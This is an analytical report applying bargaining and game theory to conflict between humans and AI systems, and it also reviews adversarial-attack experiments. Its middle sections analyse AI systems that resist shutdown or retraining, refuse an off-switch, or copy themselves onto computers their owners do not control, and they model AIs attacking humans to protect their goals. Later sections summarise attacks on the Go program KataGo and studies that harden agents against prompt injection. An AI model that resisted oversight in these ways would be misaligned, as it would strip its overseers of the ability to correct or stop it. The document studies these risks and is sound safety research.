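Bargaining can fail when the sides disagree about who would win. If war would destroy 20% of the prize and each side puts its own chance of winning at 70%, each expects 0.56 of the prize from war, and no split can give both that much. A deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 125%. Goldstein expects such disagreements between people and AI systems because nobody can translate a test score into a chance of victory, there are no past wars between them to learn from, and either side may bluff. He also thinks people may take their own victory for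 granted. If they did, they would demand at least 0.8 of the prize, and a deal would be possible only if the AI put its own chance at 25% or less.

Fearon's commitment problem arises even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose that there is a prize of 1 this year and another next year, and that whoever wins a war this year takes both, less the 20% that the war destroys. Side A has a 90% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next year. If A attacks now, it can expect

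$$0.9 \times 2 \times 0.8 = 1.44.$$

If A keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. Next year B could expect 0.72 from war, so B won't leave A more than 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to A, and A attacks because it expects more than that from war.

B could offer A all of this year's prize and half of next year's. Both would do better than by fighting, since A would get 1.5 instead of 1.44, and B would get 0.5 instead of the 0.16 it can expect from war. But A knows that B will be strong enough next year to break the promise and that nobody can make B keep it, so A has no reason to rely on the offer.

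A smaller shift in power can make a deal possible. If A's chance next year were 50% instead of 10%, peace could be worth up to 1.6 to A, and B could secure peace with concessions it would still have reason to honour. In this example, a deal is possible as long as A's chance next year is at least 30%. Fearon argued in later work that rational opponents may be able to negotiate through a gradual shift in power, and Goldstein infers that sudden shifts are among the most dangerous. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow with investment in data and computing power, sometimes in jumps, and perhaps faster if AI systems help to improve themselves. A fast shift also gives the declining side less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach a settlement, which leaves it fewer alternatives to striking.

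Prevention and pre-emption can reinforce each other. If B realises that A is about to attack because it fears B's future strength, B has a reason to strike first that it didn't have before A became worried.

Some settlements also shift power themselves. The storehouse operators could settle with the saboteur by giving him a key, but that would strengthen his position in the next dispute. Goldstein argues similarly that an AI that agreed to have an off-switch would be weaker in every later disagreement, so it might refuse even if it had no objection to what people wanted today. An agreement that allowed some self-improvement would instead shift power toward the AI.

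### When the overseer is the threat

In the argument about AI and shutdown, the AI system is the defender. The adaptive party is the human overseer, who may switch the system off or retrain it, can see how it resists, and can change methods or call for help.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models conflict between humans and AIs as a game. It considers AIs that have at least partly different goals from their owners, can anticipate what people will do, and are powerful enough that they might win a conflict but can't be sure of it. Each side can attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is anything that might stop people from pursuing their own goals. Each side attacks to disable the other permanently, because a weakened opponent could regroup and retaliate.

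| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is better for the AI whatever humans do. It raises the AI's payoff from 3,000 to 5,000 if humans ignore it, and from 0 to 1,000 if they attack. The same reasoning applies to humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This prisoner's dilemma is harsher than Schelling's problem, because reassuring each side that the other is peaceful would only make attacking more profitable.

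Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it follows from four assumptions. The winner can use resources the loser would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources, attacking is better than having to defend against an attack, and a fight is more destructive when both sides attack than when only one does. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other reasonable assumptions would lead to a stag hunt instead. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, so their model is better evidence about what might help in a bad situation than about how likely that situation is.

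They argue that ordinary property law gives humans a motive to attack. A company owns its AI and all the AI's work. A system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%, and the law allows the company to delete the old one. If the AI resists, the government would probably side with the company. Threatening to punish the AI for resisting would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

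### What a modest goal changes

The AI's payoff of 5,000 assumes that it has a use for everything humans own. A storehouse controller that valued only the temperature of the vaccines wouldn't have a use for all of it. Suppose the controller gets 3,000 if both sides leave each other alone, and 2,900 if it attacks people who would have left it alone, because attacking carries some risk. It then has no reason to attack peaceful humans. But if the humans' payoffs are unchanged, they still want to attack. The controller can foresee this, so its best choice is still to attack, even though its goal is modest.

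Whether the overseer wants to destroy the controller depends on the controller's goal. An overseer who also wants cold vaccines has little to gain from destroying a controller that keeps them cold. If the overseer gains more by leaving the controller alone than by attacking it, the two are in a stag hunt, and they will fight only if one is sufficiently afraid of the other.

The result also depends on whether the controller values cold vaccines or being the machine that keeps them cold. Suppose its owners switch it off to install a better one. The vaccines stay cold, so a controller that cares only about the vaccines should count this as almost as good as being left alone, and its payoff for being attacked rises from 0 to nearly 3,000. Ignoring humans is then better for it whatever they do. It would have reason to resist only if it expected them to let the vaccines spoil or thought its replacement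 would do worse.

Omohundro's chess robot had the goal of playing chess itself, which it couldn't do if it were shut down. So the game gives reason to expect resistance to shutdown from systems whose goals depend on their own survival, or whose overseers want a different outcome, but not from every system with a modest goal.

### A right not to be shut down

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be deleted, perhaps the most obvious way to make an AI less afraid, would be reliable. Humans would still own the AI and could still make it work for them. In their example, the result is still peace, because neither side has a reason to change its behaviour. The AI gets 1,500 from obeying and 1,000 from fighting, while humans get 3,500 from exploiting it and 3,000 from leaving it alone.

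However, this peace is sensitive to the payoffs. The law produces it only by transferring more than 1,000 from humans to the AI while leaving humans with more than 3,000. If humans would get 5,000 from attacking a passive AI before the transfer, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 works. If they would get only 3,999, no transfer works, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

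Such a right also burdens humans, so they may withdraw it later. They would have more reason to do so if they expected AIs to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein call conflict started for that reason "preemptive", but this report calls it preventive because the danger lies in the future.

### Trade instead of a truce

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. A contract not to attack each other would be useless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to bring a case. But courts can enforce small trades. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. It needs property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue so that people can't force it into bad deals by threatening to damage it.

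In this model, each honoured trade earns each side 3. A successful attack earns 5,000, but an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought.

This arithmetic leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But more trades are enough only if the discount rate is low enough. If each side discounts the future by a rate $r$ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth $3/r$, which exceeds 5,000 only when $r$ is below 0.06%. That allows a discount rate of about 24% a year if they trade daily, but only about 0.7% if they trade monthly. The result therefore depends on how much each side gains from trade in a year. At a discount rate of 5% a year, each would have to gain more than 250 a year, or 50 if the gains grew by 4% a year.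 This is the cost test in reverse, with a growing income from peace instead of a growing bill for defence.

The model also makes an attacker give up everything it earned earlier. In a three-round version, peaceful trade earns each side 4 a round, or 12 in total, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent in any round finishes with 10. If it could keep the 8 from the first two rounds, attacking in the last round would give it 18. Both sides would expect an attack in the last round, so neither would have a reason to stay peaceful in the round before, and cooperation would break down. This problem is less serious if nobody knows when trade will end, and Salib and Goldstein say that lasting cooperation depends on that uncertainty.

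When trade is worth more than conquest, each side does better by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do so, but by attacking if it expects an attack. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which peace is possible but not guaranteed. The more valuable the trade, the more likely each side can think an attack is and still prefer peace.

| Value of continued peaceful trade to each side | Number of trades | Chance of being attacked above which attacking is better |
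|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 10,002 | 3,334 | 83% |

When trade is only slightly more profitable than fighting, a suspicion of one in a thousand is enough to start a war. The rights therefore make peace possible, but it is safe only when the gains from trade are large. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights before AIs are strong enough to be a threat, so that people show their peaceful intentions when they could have gained more by dominating the AIs.

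Their evidence that trade reduces violence comes from human groups. In one randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but none of those voters could have eliminated the other side in a single attack and taken everything it owned.

### Will the trade last?

Peaceful trade also requires humans to have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. A lawyer who can earn \$1,000 an hour may pay an accountant \$300 to do taxes she could do herself in half an hour, because she can earn \$500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use the chips for work it values more. But people need energy to live, and an AI that is short of energy may do better to take that energy and do the maintenance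 itself.

Their example is an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible, so it always has a use for more computing time. A storehouse controller needs little beyond electricity and spare parts. A modest goal therefore weakens the incentive to trade as well as to conquer. If the controller's owners wanted to replace it with something they valued more, its few orders for spare parts would give them little reason to keep it.

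An AI can also use its earnings to become more powerful, until it has nothing to fear from war or gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, require them to disclose how they use their computing power, and impose severe penalties for violations. People could also develop better defences, or make sure a successful AI attack would destroy things the AI values, such as chip factories. Fines become a threat once an AI has property to lose. But as Goldstein points out in his paper on war, a limit on self-improvement is itself a bargain about future power, so an AI may resist it.

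Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights might only postpone a war until AIs were stronger. They reply that a delay is still an improvement, because without rights, moderately powerful AIs would attack as soon as they had a good opportunity. This reply assumes that people and AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma without the rights. If they would be in a stag hunt instead, peace might last without the rights, and the extra power that AIs gained from them could make things worse.

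### More than two players

The game treats humans as a single player, but a real shutdown decision would begin with one company. Salib and Goldstein note that the company would get most of the benefits of replacing an AI, while everybody who might take its side would share the risk of retaliation. The company may therefore strike when humanity as a whole would prefer to wait. Sandler and Siqueira found the opposite result, in which countries did too little because the benefits of action spread to others. Defenders do too much at the source when outsiders share mainly in the danger, and too little when outsiders share mainly in the benefits.

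Outsiders can also make conquest less profitable. In the two-player game, a winner keeps everything because nobody is left to take it. If other countries, companies or AIs have an even chance of depriving any surviving attacker of its gains, a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 2,500 on average, less than the 3,000 from peace. A fight between two attackers is then worth 500 to each. Attacking is now better only if the chance of being attacked is above 50%, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt even without trade.

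An AI's dependence on people can also reduce its incentive to attack them. If it needs them to run power stations and replace broken machines, it gains less by defeating them. The incentive may return as robots take over this work.

Extra players don't always help, though. A company that fears being overtaken by a rival may rush its decisions, and AIs with similar goals might join forces. Goldstein suggests building AIs with varied designs to make coordination harder, and giving them ties to existing countries so that they don't form their own side.

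### Keeping a conflict limited

Both sides' choices in the matrix are all or nothing. Goldstein considers why real opponents sometimes stop short of total war. In his example, each side gets 0.4 in a limited war and 0.1 in a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. This is another stag hunt, and a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

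Opponents often coordinate without talking by relying on what Schelling called focal points, conspicuous stopping places such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These work best when both sides have something similar to protect, since each may spare the other's cities in the hope of saving its own. Goldstein worries that AIs may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare, and that their data centres may stand inside human cities. He suggests creating some symmetry, perhaps by giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers.

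These proposals suit a conflict between something like two states. A storehouse controller and its owners have many smaller steps available between obedience and war. The controller might ask for a delay until the vaccines are safe, or start again from a backup copy. Its owners might turn it off for an hour to repair it. In the two-choice game, even that repair counts as an attack if it changes the controller's goal, and the controller can only submit or fight back.

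### Other ways to deal with the threat

In the cost test with 4% growth, the strike reduced the expected cost from 100 to 50. If the operators could move the vaccines permanently out of the saboteur's reach for 40, that would be cheaper still. Several of the models' assumptions rule out options like this.

| Alternative | What the defender needs | Assumptions that remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Similar estimates of who would win, and promises that both sides will still want to keep | Power shifts suddenly, or the deal itself shifts power, and nobody can enforce it |
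| Concealing the target | Something that the attacker doesn't know and can't easily find out | Each side knows everything important about the other |
| Moving the target | A place that the attacker can't reach | There is one fixed prize, and the attacker can reach it anywhere |
| Relying on a shared enforcer | A third party that can restrain both sides | There are only two players, or the attacker can defeat the enforcer |

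Hiding where the vaccines are keeps the saboteur from attacking them, but if he doesn't know how well the operators can defend themselves, he may overestimate his chances and refuse a reasonable deal. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs broad privacy rights partly because people who can't judge an AI's abilities are more likely to end up fighting it.

Moving can also look like aggression. Sending vaccines to another town doesn't threaten the saboteur, but an AI that copies itself to computers its owners don't control takes away their ability to switch it off, even if it is only trying to protect its goal. This gives the owners a new reason to act quickly, so this kind of local absorption could start the conflict it was meant to avoid.

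A shared enforcer can solve several of these problems. If the three storehouse owners each pay 10 towards a police force, they can fund the action against the saboteur that none of them would have paid for alone. A lawful arrest may also make fewer enemies than a private attack. And if both sides expect the police to punish whoever strikes first, each has less to fear from the other. The police still act against the source, so the defender doesn't have to become powerful enough to do it.

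Countries often have no such enforcer above them, so theories of war often assume that none exists. But a storehouse controller that detects the saboteur can tell the operators, who can call the police. It loses that option only if the operators are the people it is defending against.

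## Simulations and machine tests: random damage against chosen attack

The game models assume that an attacker can find the weak spot in a defence. Researchers have tested how much this matters by damaging the same system first at random and then at chosen points.

A saboteur can attack the storehouse in several ways. He may study a plan of it once and work down a list of the places where a hit would do the most damage. He may instead reassess after every blow, because the damage changes which place is best to hit next. Or the operators may repair what he hit, so that he has to find a way round the repair. Premise 3, that local defences eventually fail against escalation, is mainly about this last kind of attack, but the best-known experiment tests attacks that follow a list fixed in advance.

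### Removing the best-connected parts

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One is a random graph, in which links join nodes at random, so most nodes have roughly four links. The other is a scale-free network, which grows one node at a time. Each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links, so a few nodes become hubs while most have few links. Albert and colleagues removed nodes either at random or in order from most to least connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes.

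Removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random left its path lengths unchanged, while removing the best-connected 5% doubled them. In the random graph, the choice of nodes made little difference because no node mattered much more than any other.

They repeated the test on a map of 6,209 Internet domains and a sample of 325,729 web pages. Random loss of 2.5% of the domains had no effect on path length, but losing the best-connected 2.5%, about 155 domains, more than tripled it. Under attack, the Internet map broke into fragments once 3% of its nodes were removed. The web sample broke up at 6.7% and the artificial scale-free network at 18%. All three kept a large connected cluster at high rates of random loss.

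Albert and colleagues put the break-up point of the random graph at 28%, which looks too low for random losses. Removing a fraction $f$ of the nodes leaves the remaining nodes with $4(1-f)$ links on average, and a large random graph keeps one big cluster as long as that average is above 1, so it should hold together until 75% of the nodes are gone. Random graphs therefore probably survive accidents better than the paper suggests, though this doesn't affect the contrast between random damage and chosen attack in scale-free networks.

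Scale-free networks can also break apart under random damage. Link, LaViolette and colleagues studied a network resembling the Internet in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*. When each node has a 50% chance of failing, only about a quarter of the surviving nodes stay connected in one large cluster.

*Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) describes later simulations in which the attacker recalculates the ranking after each removal. That attacker responds to the damage but not to a defender. In Albert and colleagues' test, nobody repairs nodes or reroutes traffic.

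### Where the Internet keeps its hubs

In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) reply that the network of routers, the machines that forward Internet traffic, has no such central hubs. A router can handle only a limited amount of traffic, so the more links it has, the less each can carry. Long links are also expensive. Engineers therefore build the core from routers with a few fast links each, and put highly connected routers at the edge, where they gather traffic from many users with slower connections. The paper's main example is Abilene, an American academic network with core routers in eleven cities. If a hub at the edge fails, its own users lose their connection, but hardly anyone else does.

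Doyle and colleagues designed two small networks with exactly the same numbers of links per node. One had its hubs in the centre, and the other resembled Abilene and could carry about 118 times as much traffic. They then repeatedly removed the router whose loss would do the most damage, rerouting traffic each time, until about a fifth of the routers were gone. The network with central hubs was fragile, while the Abilene-like network carried more traffic after substantial damage than the other did intact. This was partly because it started with far more capacity, but it also tolerated the worst-case removals well. The number of links per node therefore does not determine whether a network has a fatal weak spot.

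However, the two papers examined different maps. Albert and colleagues used a map of domains, and a domain can be a provider's whole network rather than a single router. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* objects that it is unclear what "disabling" a provider such as Sprintlink would mean physically, and *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) calls such an attack unrealistic.

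The Internet is still vulnerable to a chosen attack. Doyle and colleagues argue that its design copes well when parts stop working, whether by accident or attack, but is extremely fragile when parts keep running and misbehave. Viruses and floods of bogus traffic, for example, exploit the same mechanisms that let the network recover from ordinary faults. This resembles the difference between crash faults and Byzantine faults. An attacker who understood the router network would look for something to hijack instead of attacking the hubs. Albert and colleagues were probably wrong about where the Internet's weak point is, but right that an attacker can do far more harm than random damage.

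### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A node in a simulation can't learn from an attack, but a program that plays the board game Go can. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could obtain its evaluation of any position, but had no access to its internal workings.

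The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, by tricking KataGo into ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. So they trained another attacker against the patched program. This one lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. It also beat the unpatched program in 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

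Both attackers play Go badly and lose to human amateurs. People had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. Ordinary games are the closest equivalent here to random damage, and KataGo's long record of surviving them did not reveal the weaknesses that a purposeful search found. Once the ring attack was known, it could be used without another search. A Go expert on the team learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

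KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the original network's design.

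| Defence | Wins by an earlier attacker | Wins by an attacker trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against ending games early | 0 of 1,000 | 95.7% at 4,096 positions per move |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2023 version | 0 of 50 | 47% at 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Under 5% | 81% at 512, but 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% at 65,536 |

Each defence worked well against a fixed attacker but much less well against one that could train again. Against a later version of KataGo with more training from ring positions, retraining raised an attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. Most of the successful new attackers still used a ring, with a slightly different shape or other stones inside it. KataGo had apparently learned to recognize particular rings rather than the general pattern.

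The 4% in the table doesn't establish that the nine rounds of repair succeeded. The attacker stopped improving at that level, but the final attacker from the nine rounds won 42% of its games against the same defender, even when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. Three of the intermediate defenders had also looked unusually strong until that final attacker beat them, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the attackers trained against those three had got stuck. We therefore can't tell from a low success rate alone whether the defence is good or the particular attacker got stuck.

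The defences did make attacks take more computing power. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might make beating KataGo require too much computing power to be practical. Tseng and colleagues found that repairing a known weakness took little computing power, while finding the attacks took eighteen times as much as training against them. They suggest that more efficient ways of finding many different attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

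### Does repeated hardening converge?

Most research since then concerns language models and the software agents built on them. *CoDeL* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The paper lets both sides learn, then freezes one at a time.

| Who learns | Attacker's success at the start | Attacker's success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% after ten rounds |
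| Only the defender | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, eventually 0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

A defender that keeps learning can limit an attacker that also learns, at least when they train together. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which the attacker found a method, the defender learned to resist it and the attacker moved on. Meanwhile, the defender's robustness on separate tests rose fairly steadily. But some attackers in that project settled into a narrow class of methods, the same problem that made Go defenders look stronger than they were.

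An attack success rate can keep falling without approaching zero. *CHASE* (2026) scored a model's harmful answers under attacks kept out of training. The score fell from 0.272 to 0.162 to 0.115 over three rounds, which the authors interpret as convergence. The second drop was about 43% of the first. If each later drop were also about 43% of the one before, the score would level off at about 0.08, although two drops are very little to extrapolate from. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested a trained model against four attack methods that adapt to it. Their success rates fell from 45–62% to 7–25%.

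Whether a low attack success rate is good enough depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 3.2% chance of success, as at the end of the *CoDeL* run, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. That could be acceptable for a spam filter, but not for a storehouse where one successful attack would ruin the whole stock.

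Other results show less sign of convergence. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), which sets attackers against defenders in code security, the attacker failed in all of the last three vulnerable rounds. The authors don't claim convergence, because an attacker with a constant 45% success rate would fail three times in a row about 17% of the time. When they changed the type of weakness every round, the attacker's success rate fluctuated around 33% and did not collapse at the end.

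Defenders did worst in Heldt, Turk and colleagues' *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), where AI agents attacked and repaired real software. The attacker could read each repair before trying again, and it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This win rate overstates how often attackers got past a working repair, because the attacker also won when a repair broke the software, and many rounds belonged to the same contest. In a separate analysis of cases where the defender had stopped the original attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18%). Some of those intervals covered unfinished repairs.

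How much the defender learns from each failure also matters. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) presents a system that can build an effective defence from a single observed failure, but it works less well when the attacker adapts. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) tries to give the defender an advantage by letting its test attacker read the code that checks an agent's work and by carrying fixes from one task over to others. The paper reports that defences built this way can resist a stronger attacker that lacks the same information. The storehouse operators could do something similar by giving the building plans to someone they hire to test the defences.

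These experiments suggest that repeated hardening can converge against a particular kind of attacker in a fixed setting. They give much less reason to expect the hardened system to withstand an attacker who starts afresh after the last repair, which is how the Go defences failed.

### Defenders that can only repair

These tests are evidence about Premise 3, but not about whether a defender would attack the source or benefit from doing so. KataGo can place a stone or pass, but it can't find out who is training its opponent, limit how many practice games the opponent gets or refuse to play. The defenders in the later experiments could change their software or their responses, but couldn't act against the attacker.

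The attackers were also unusual in that they lost nothing by failing, so no defence could deter them. In Zhuang and Bier's model, by contrast, a strong enough defence makes the attacker give up. Many of the attackers could also practise on an exact copy of the target that never changed or detected suspicious activity. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while the attacker is still learning, which would remove the advantage of practising without any action at the source.

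A better local defence may exist even though several have failed. Tseng and colleagues note that human players can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack.

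## Laboratory experiments: do people and language models strike first?

The Go programs could only fix their own play. Economists and psychologists have built games in which people can also strike first, and researchers now give similar games to language models. The results are relevant to Step 5 of the argument, which says that a robust defender takes source action.

### Striking out of fear

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game for two strangers at separate computers. Each starts with 1,500 yen and has one minute to choose whether to push a button. The first to push pays 100 yen, which takes 1,000 yen from the other player and disables that player's button. If nobody pushes, both keep their 1,500 yen. A player can therefore push to protect their money, but not to gain more.

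Almost half of the participants pushed, according to a summary in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017). In another version, only one of the two players could push, so that player had nothing to fear, and 1 of the 26 people in that position pushed. With so few people, the true rate could be as high as about 20%, still well below half. Spiteful players would have had a reason to push in both versions, so most of the pushes in the first version probably came from fear.

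The fear was not unreasonable. Let $q$ be the chance that the other player tries to push, $c$ the cost of pushing and $L$ the loss to the victim. Suppose that when both push, each is equally likely to be first. A player who holds back loses $qL$ on average, while one who pushes pays $c$, or loses $L$ if the other was faster. Pushing then saves money if

$$q > \frac{2c}{c+L}.$$

| Version | Starting money | Loss to the victim | Chance of attack above which pushing saves money | Share who pushed |
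|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | Almost half; 29–32% in a second comparison |
| 2017 | 1,000 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the 2013 experiment, a player who correctly guessed the strike rate would have done better to strike too. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the game's development, Simunovic calls holding back the benefit-maximizing choice, but that is true only if few enough other players strike.

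The 2017 version, with 176 Japanese students, had a smaller loss and fewer strikes. At that strike rate, a player would have kept about 40 yen more on average by not striking. Every player in this experiment could be attacked, so it did not repeat the comparison with safe players, which still depends mainly on those 26 people. Men struck far more often than women, at 30% compared with 5%.

Fear does not seem to fully explain preemptive strikes. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) expected more strikes against groups of three than against single people because they thought groups would be more frightening. Instead, they found the highest rate of strikes when a group of three faced one person.

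These experiments compare a human threat with no threat, but the argument for an expanding defender depends on the difference between a human threat and a natural one. To measure that difference, an experimenter could replace the other player with a computer that takes 1,000 yen at random, and let participants pay 100 yen to switch it off. Participants would need to know that the computer takes the money exactly as often as earlier human players struck. If they switched off the computer as often as they struck at people, the strikes would look like ordinary insurance. If they struck at people more often, something about facing another person would be causing the extra strikes. They might also strike at people less often, because they were reluctant to take 1,000 yen from someone.

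### Weapons, secrecy and trade

A single minute leaves no time for trust to develop. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) used a longer game in which two players earn money over many rounds and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses all his earnings, earns much less from then on and can't strike back. Abbink and de Haan used four versions to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust considerably reduced the hostility. Up to 80% of players struck, according to *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), although nobody could make money by striking.

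Abbink, Dong and Huang then added weapons. In each of twelve rounds, a player could buy one for 1 Australian dollar, and a player with more weapons than his opponent could pay \$1.50 to deactivate the opponent. If the two had equal numbers, a strike destroyed both. The experiment had four versions and 228 student players.

| Version | Pairs in which somebody struck |
|---|---|
| Equal start, each sees the other's weapons | 13 of 29 (45%) |
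| Equal start, weapons hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a weapon ahead, weapons visible | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| The same head start, plus trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

In the first version, twelve pairs bought a weapon every round, stayed level and never struck. Each of those players spent \$12 on weapons, while the average participant in the experiment took home \$31.50. In the other seventeen pairs, one player got ahead at some point. Thirteen of these leads ended in a strike, nine of them immediately.

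Hiding the weapons made the game far more peaceful. In sixteen pairs one player was ahead without knowing it, and none of those players struck. Zhuang and Bier's advice that defenders should advertise their investments can still hold for defences such as a fence, which can't be used to attack the saboteur. The weapons in this game worked for both attack and defence, so a player who could see his opponent's stock could also see when it was safe to strike. Players bought about as many weapons when they were hidden, so secrecy did not reduce spending and may not have reduced their fear.

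In the third version, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a weapon apart, so the weaker one could have taken the lead with his next purchase. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half weapons. The stronger player seems to have struck when he was about to lose his advantage, as in the cost test above, where a falling chance of success made a strike urgent.

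With trade, players who agreed on the shares could divide an extra \$7 each round, in place of separate earnings of between \$1.70 and \$3.40. A strike ended trade permanently. Strikes fell from 70% of pairs to 27%. This is better evidence for Salib and Goldstein's proposal than the trial with Israeli voters, because one side could eliminate the other in a single attack. But the attacker couldn't take the victim's money, whereas the winner does in Salib and Goldstein's model. Players also kept buying weapons at about the same rate.

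### Striking a rival who can't attack yet

In those games people struck opponents who could strike them. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) removed that danger to test Fearon's commitment problem by itself. In each of two stages, a rising player offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens. Only the declining player can start a fight, which costs each side 5 tokens and gives the winner all 20.

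The declining player has an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second. Fighting at once is worth $0.8 \times 20 - 5 = 11$ tokens to him on average. The rising player can offer at most 10 tokens in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so in theory the declining player should always fight. If his first chance is 70% instead of 80%, fighting is worth only 9 tokens. An offer of 9 or 10 should then satisfy him, and there should be no wars.

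People were much less consistent than that. Declining players fought immediately in 57% of games when theory predicted they would and in 41% when it predicted they wouldn't. When the rising player had offered all 10 tokens, the most they could offer, declining players fought in 47% of games where that wasn't quite enough and in 25% of games where it was. So the commitment problem makes people more likely to fight.

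Declining players had good reason to doubt promises about the second stage, where the average offer was about half a token. Another version made the rising player's promises binding, and the rate of fighting fell to 44%. But in 42% of cases the rising player promised less than the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from war, and 60% of those offers led to a fight. Even among offers of at least 11 tokens, 32% led to a fight.

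Letting players message each other before each round, or play repeatedly with the same partner, also reduced the number of wars. When a fight cost each side 9 tokens instead of 5, wars almost disappeared as long as the rising player offered as much as possible at first. These are the same alternatives that follow from the bargaining models, and they partly work even on people who don't calculate as the models assume.

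### When the defender can only defend

The psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues have studied contests with fixed roles. An attacker and a defender each spend part of a sum of money, and neither gets back what he spends. If the attacker spends more, he takes whatever the defender has left. Otherwise, each keeps the rest of his own money. Defenders generally spend more than attackers, and most attacks fail. Because the defender cannot act at the source, the contests are evidence about Premise 3. They suggest that people with something to lose will often pay enough to keep it.

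A defender might also give the attacker resources so that the attacker has less reason to attack. Reddmann (2024), a doctoral thesis supervised by De Dreu, has a chapter with two experiments on this. According to its title, transfers of resources reduce conflict but do not eliminate it.

All these experiments have small stakes, and most of their participants are students. In *Preventive Wars*, fighting was worth about half a token more on average than accepting 10 tokens, or one and a half US cents. With so little at stake, somebody might fight out of boredom or curiosity. Larger stakes could make people more cautious, but they also increase the loss from being struck first, and the fall in strikes between the 2013 and 2017 versions of the button game suggests that people respond to that loss.

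A more serious problem is that the experiments leave out options the storehouse operators have and the risk of prison they face. The player with the button can't buy a lock, hide his money or call the police, and nobody will prosecute him for attacking a stranger who had done nothing. The experiments are therefore better evidence that fear can make ordinary people strike first than of how often it does so outside the laboratory.

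### Language models in simulated crises

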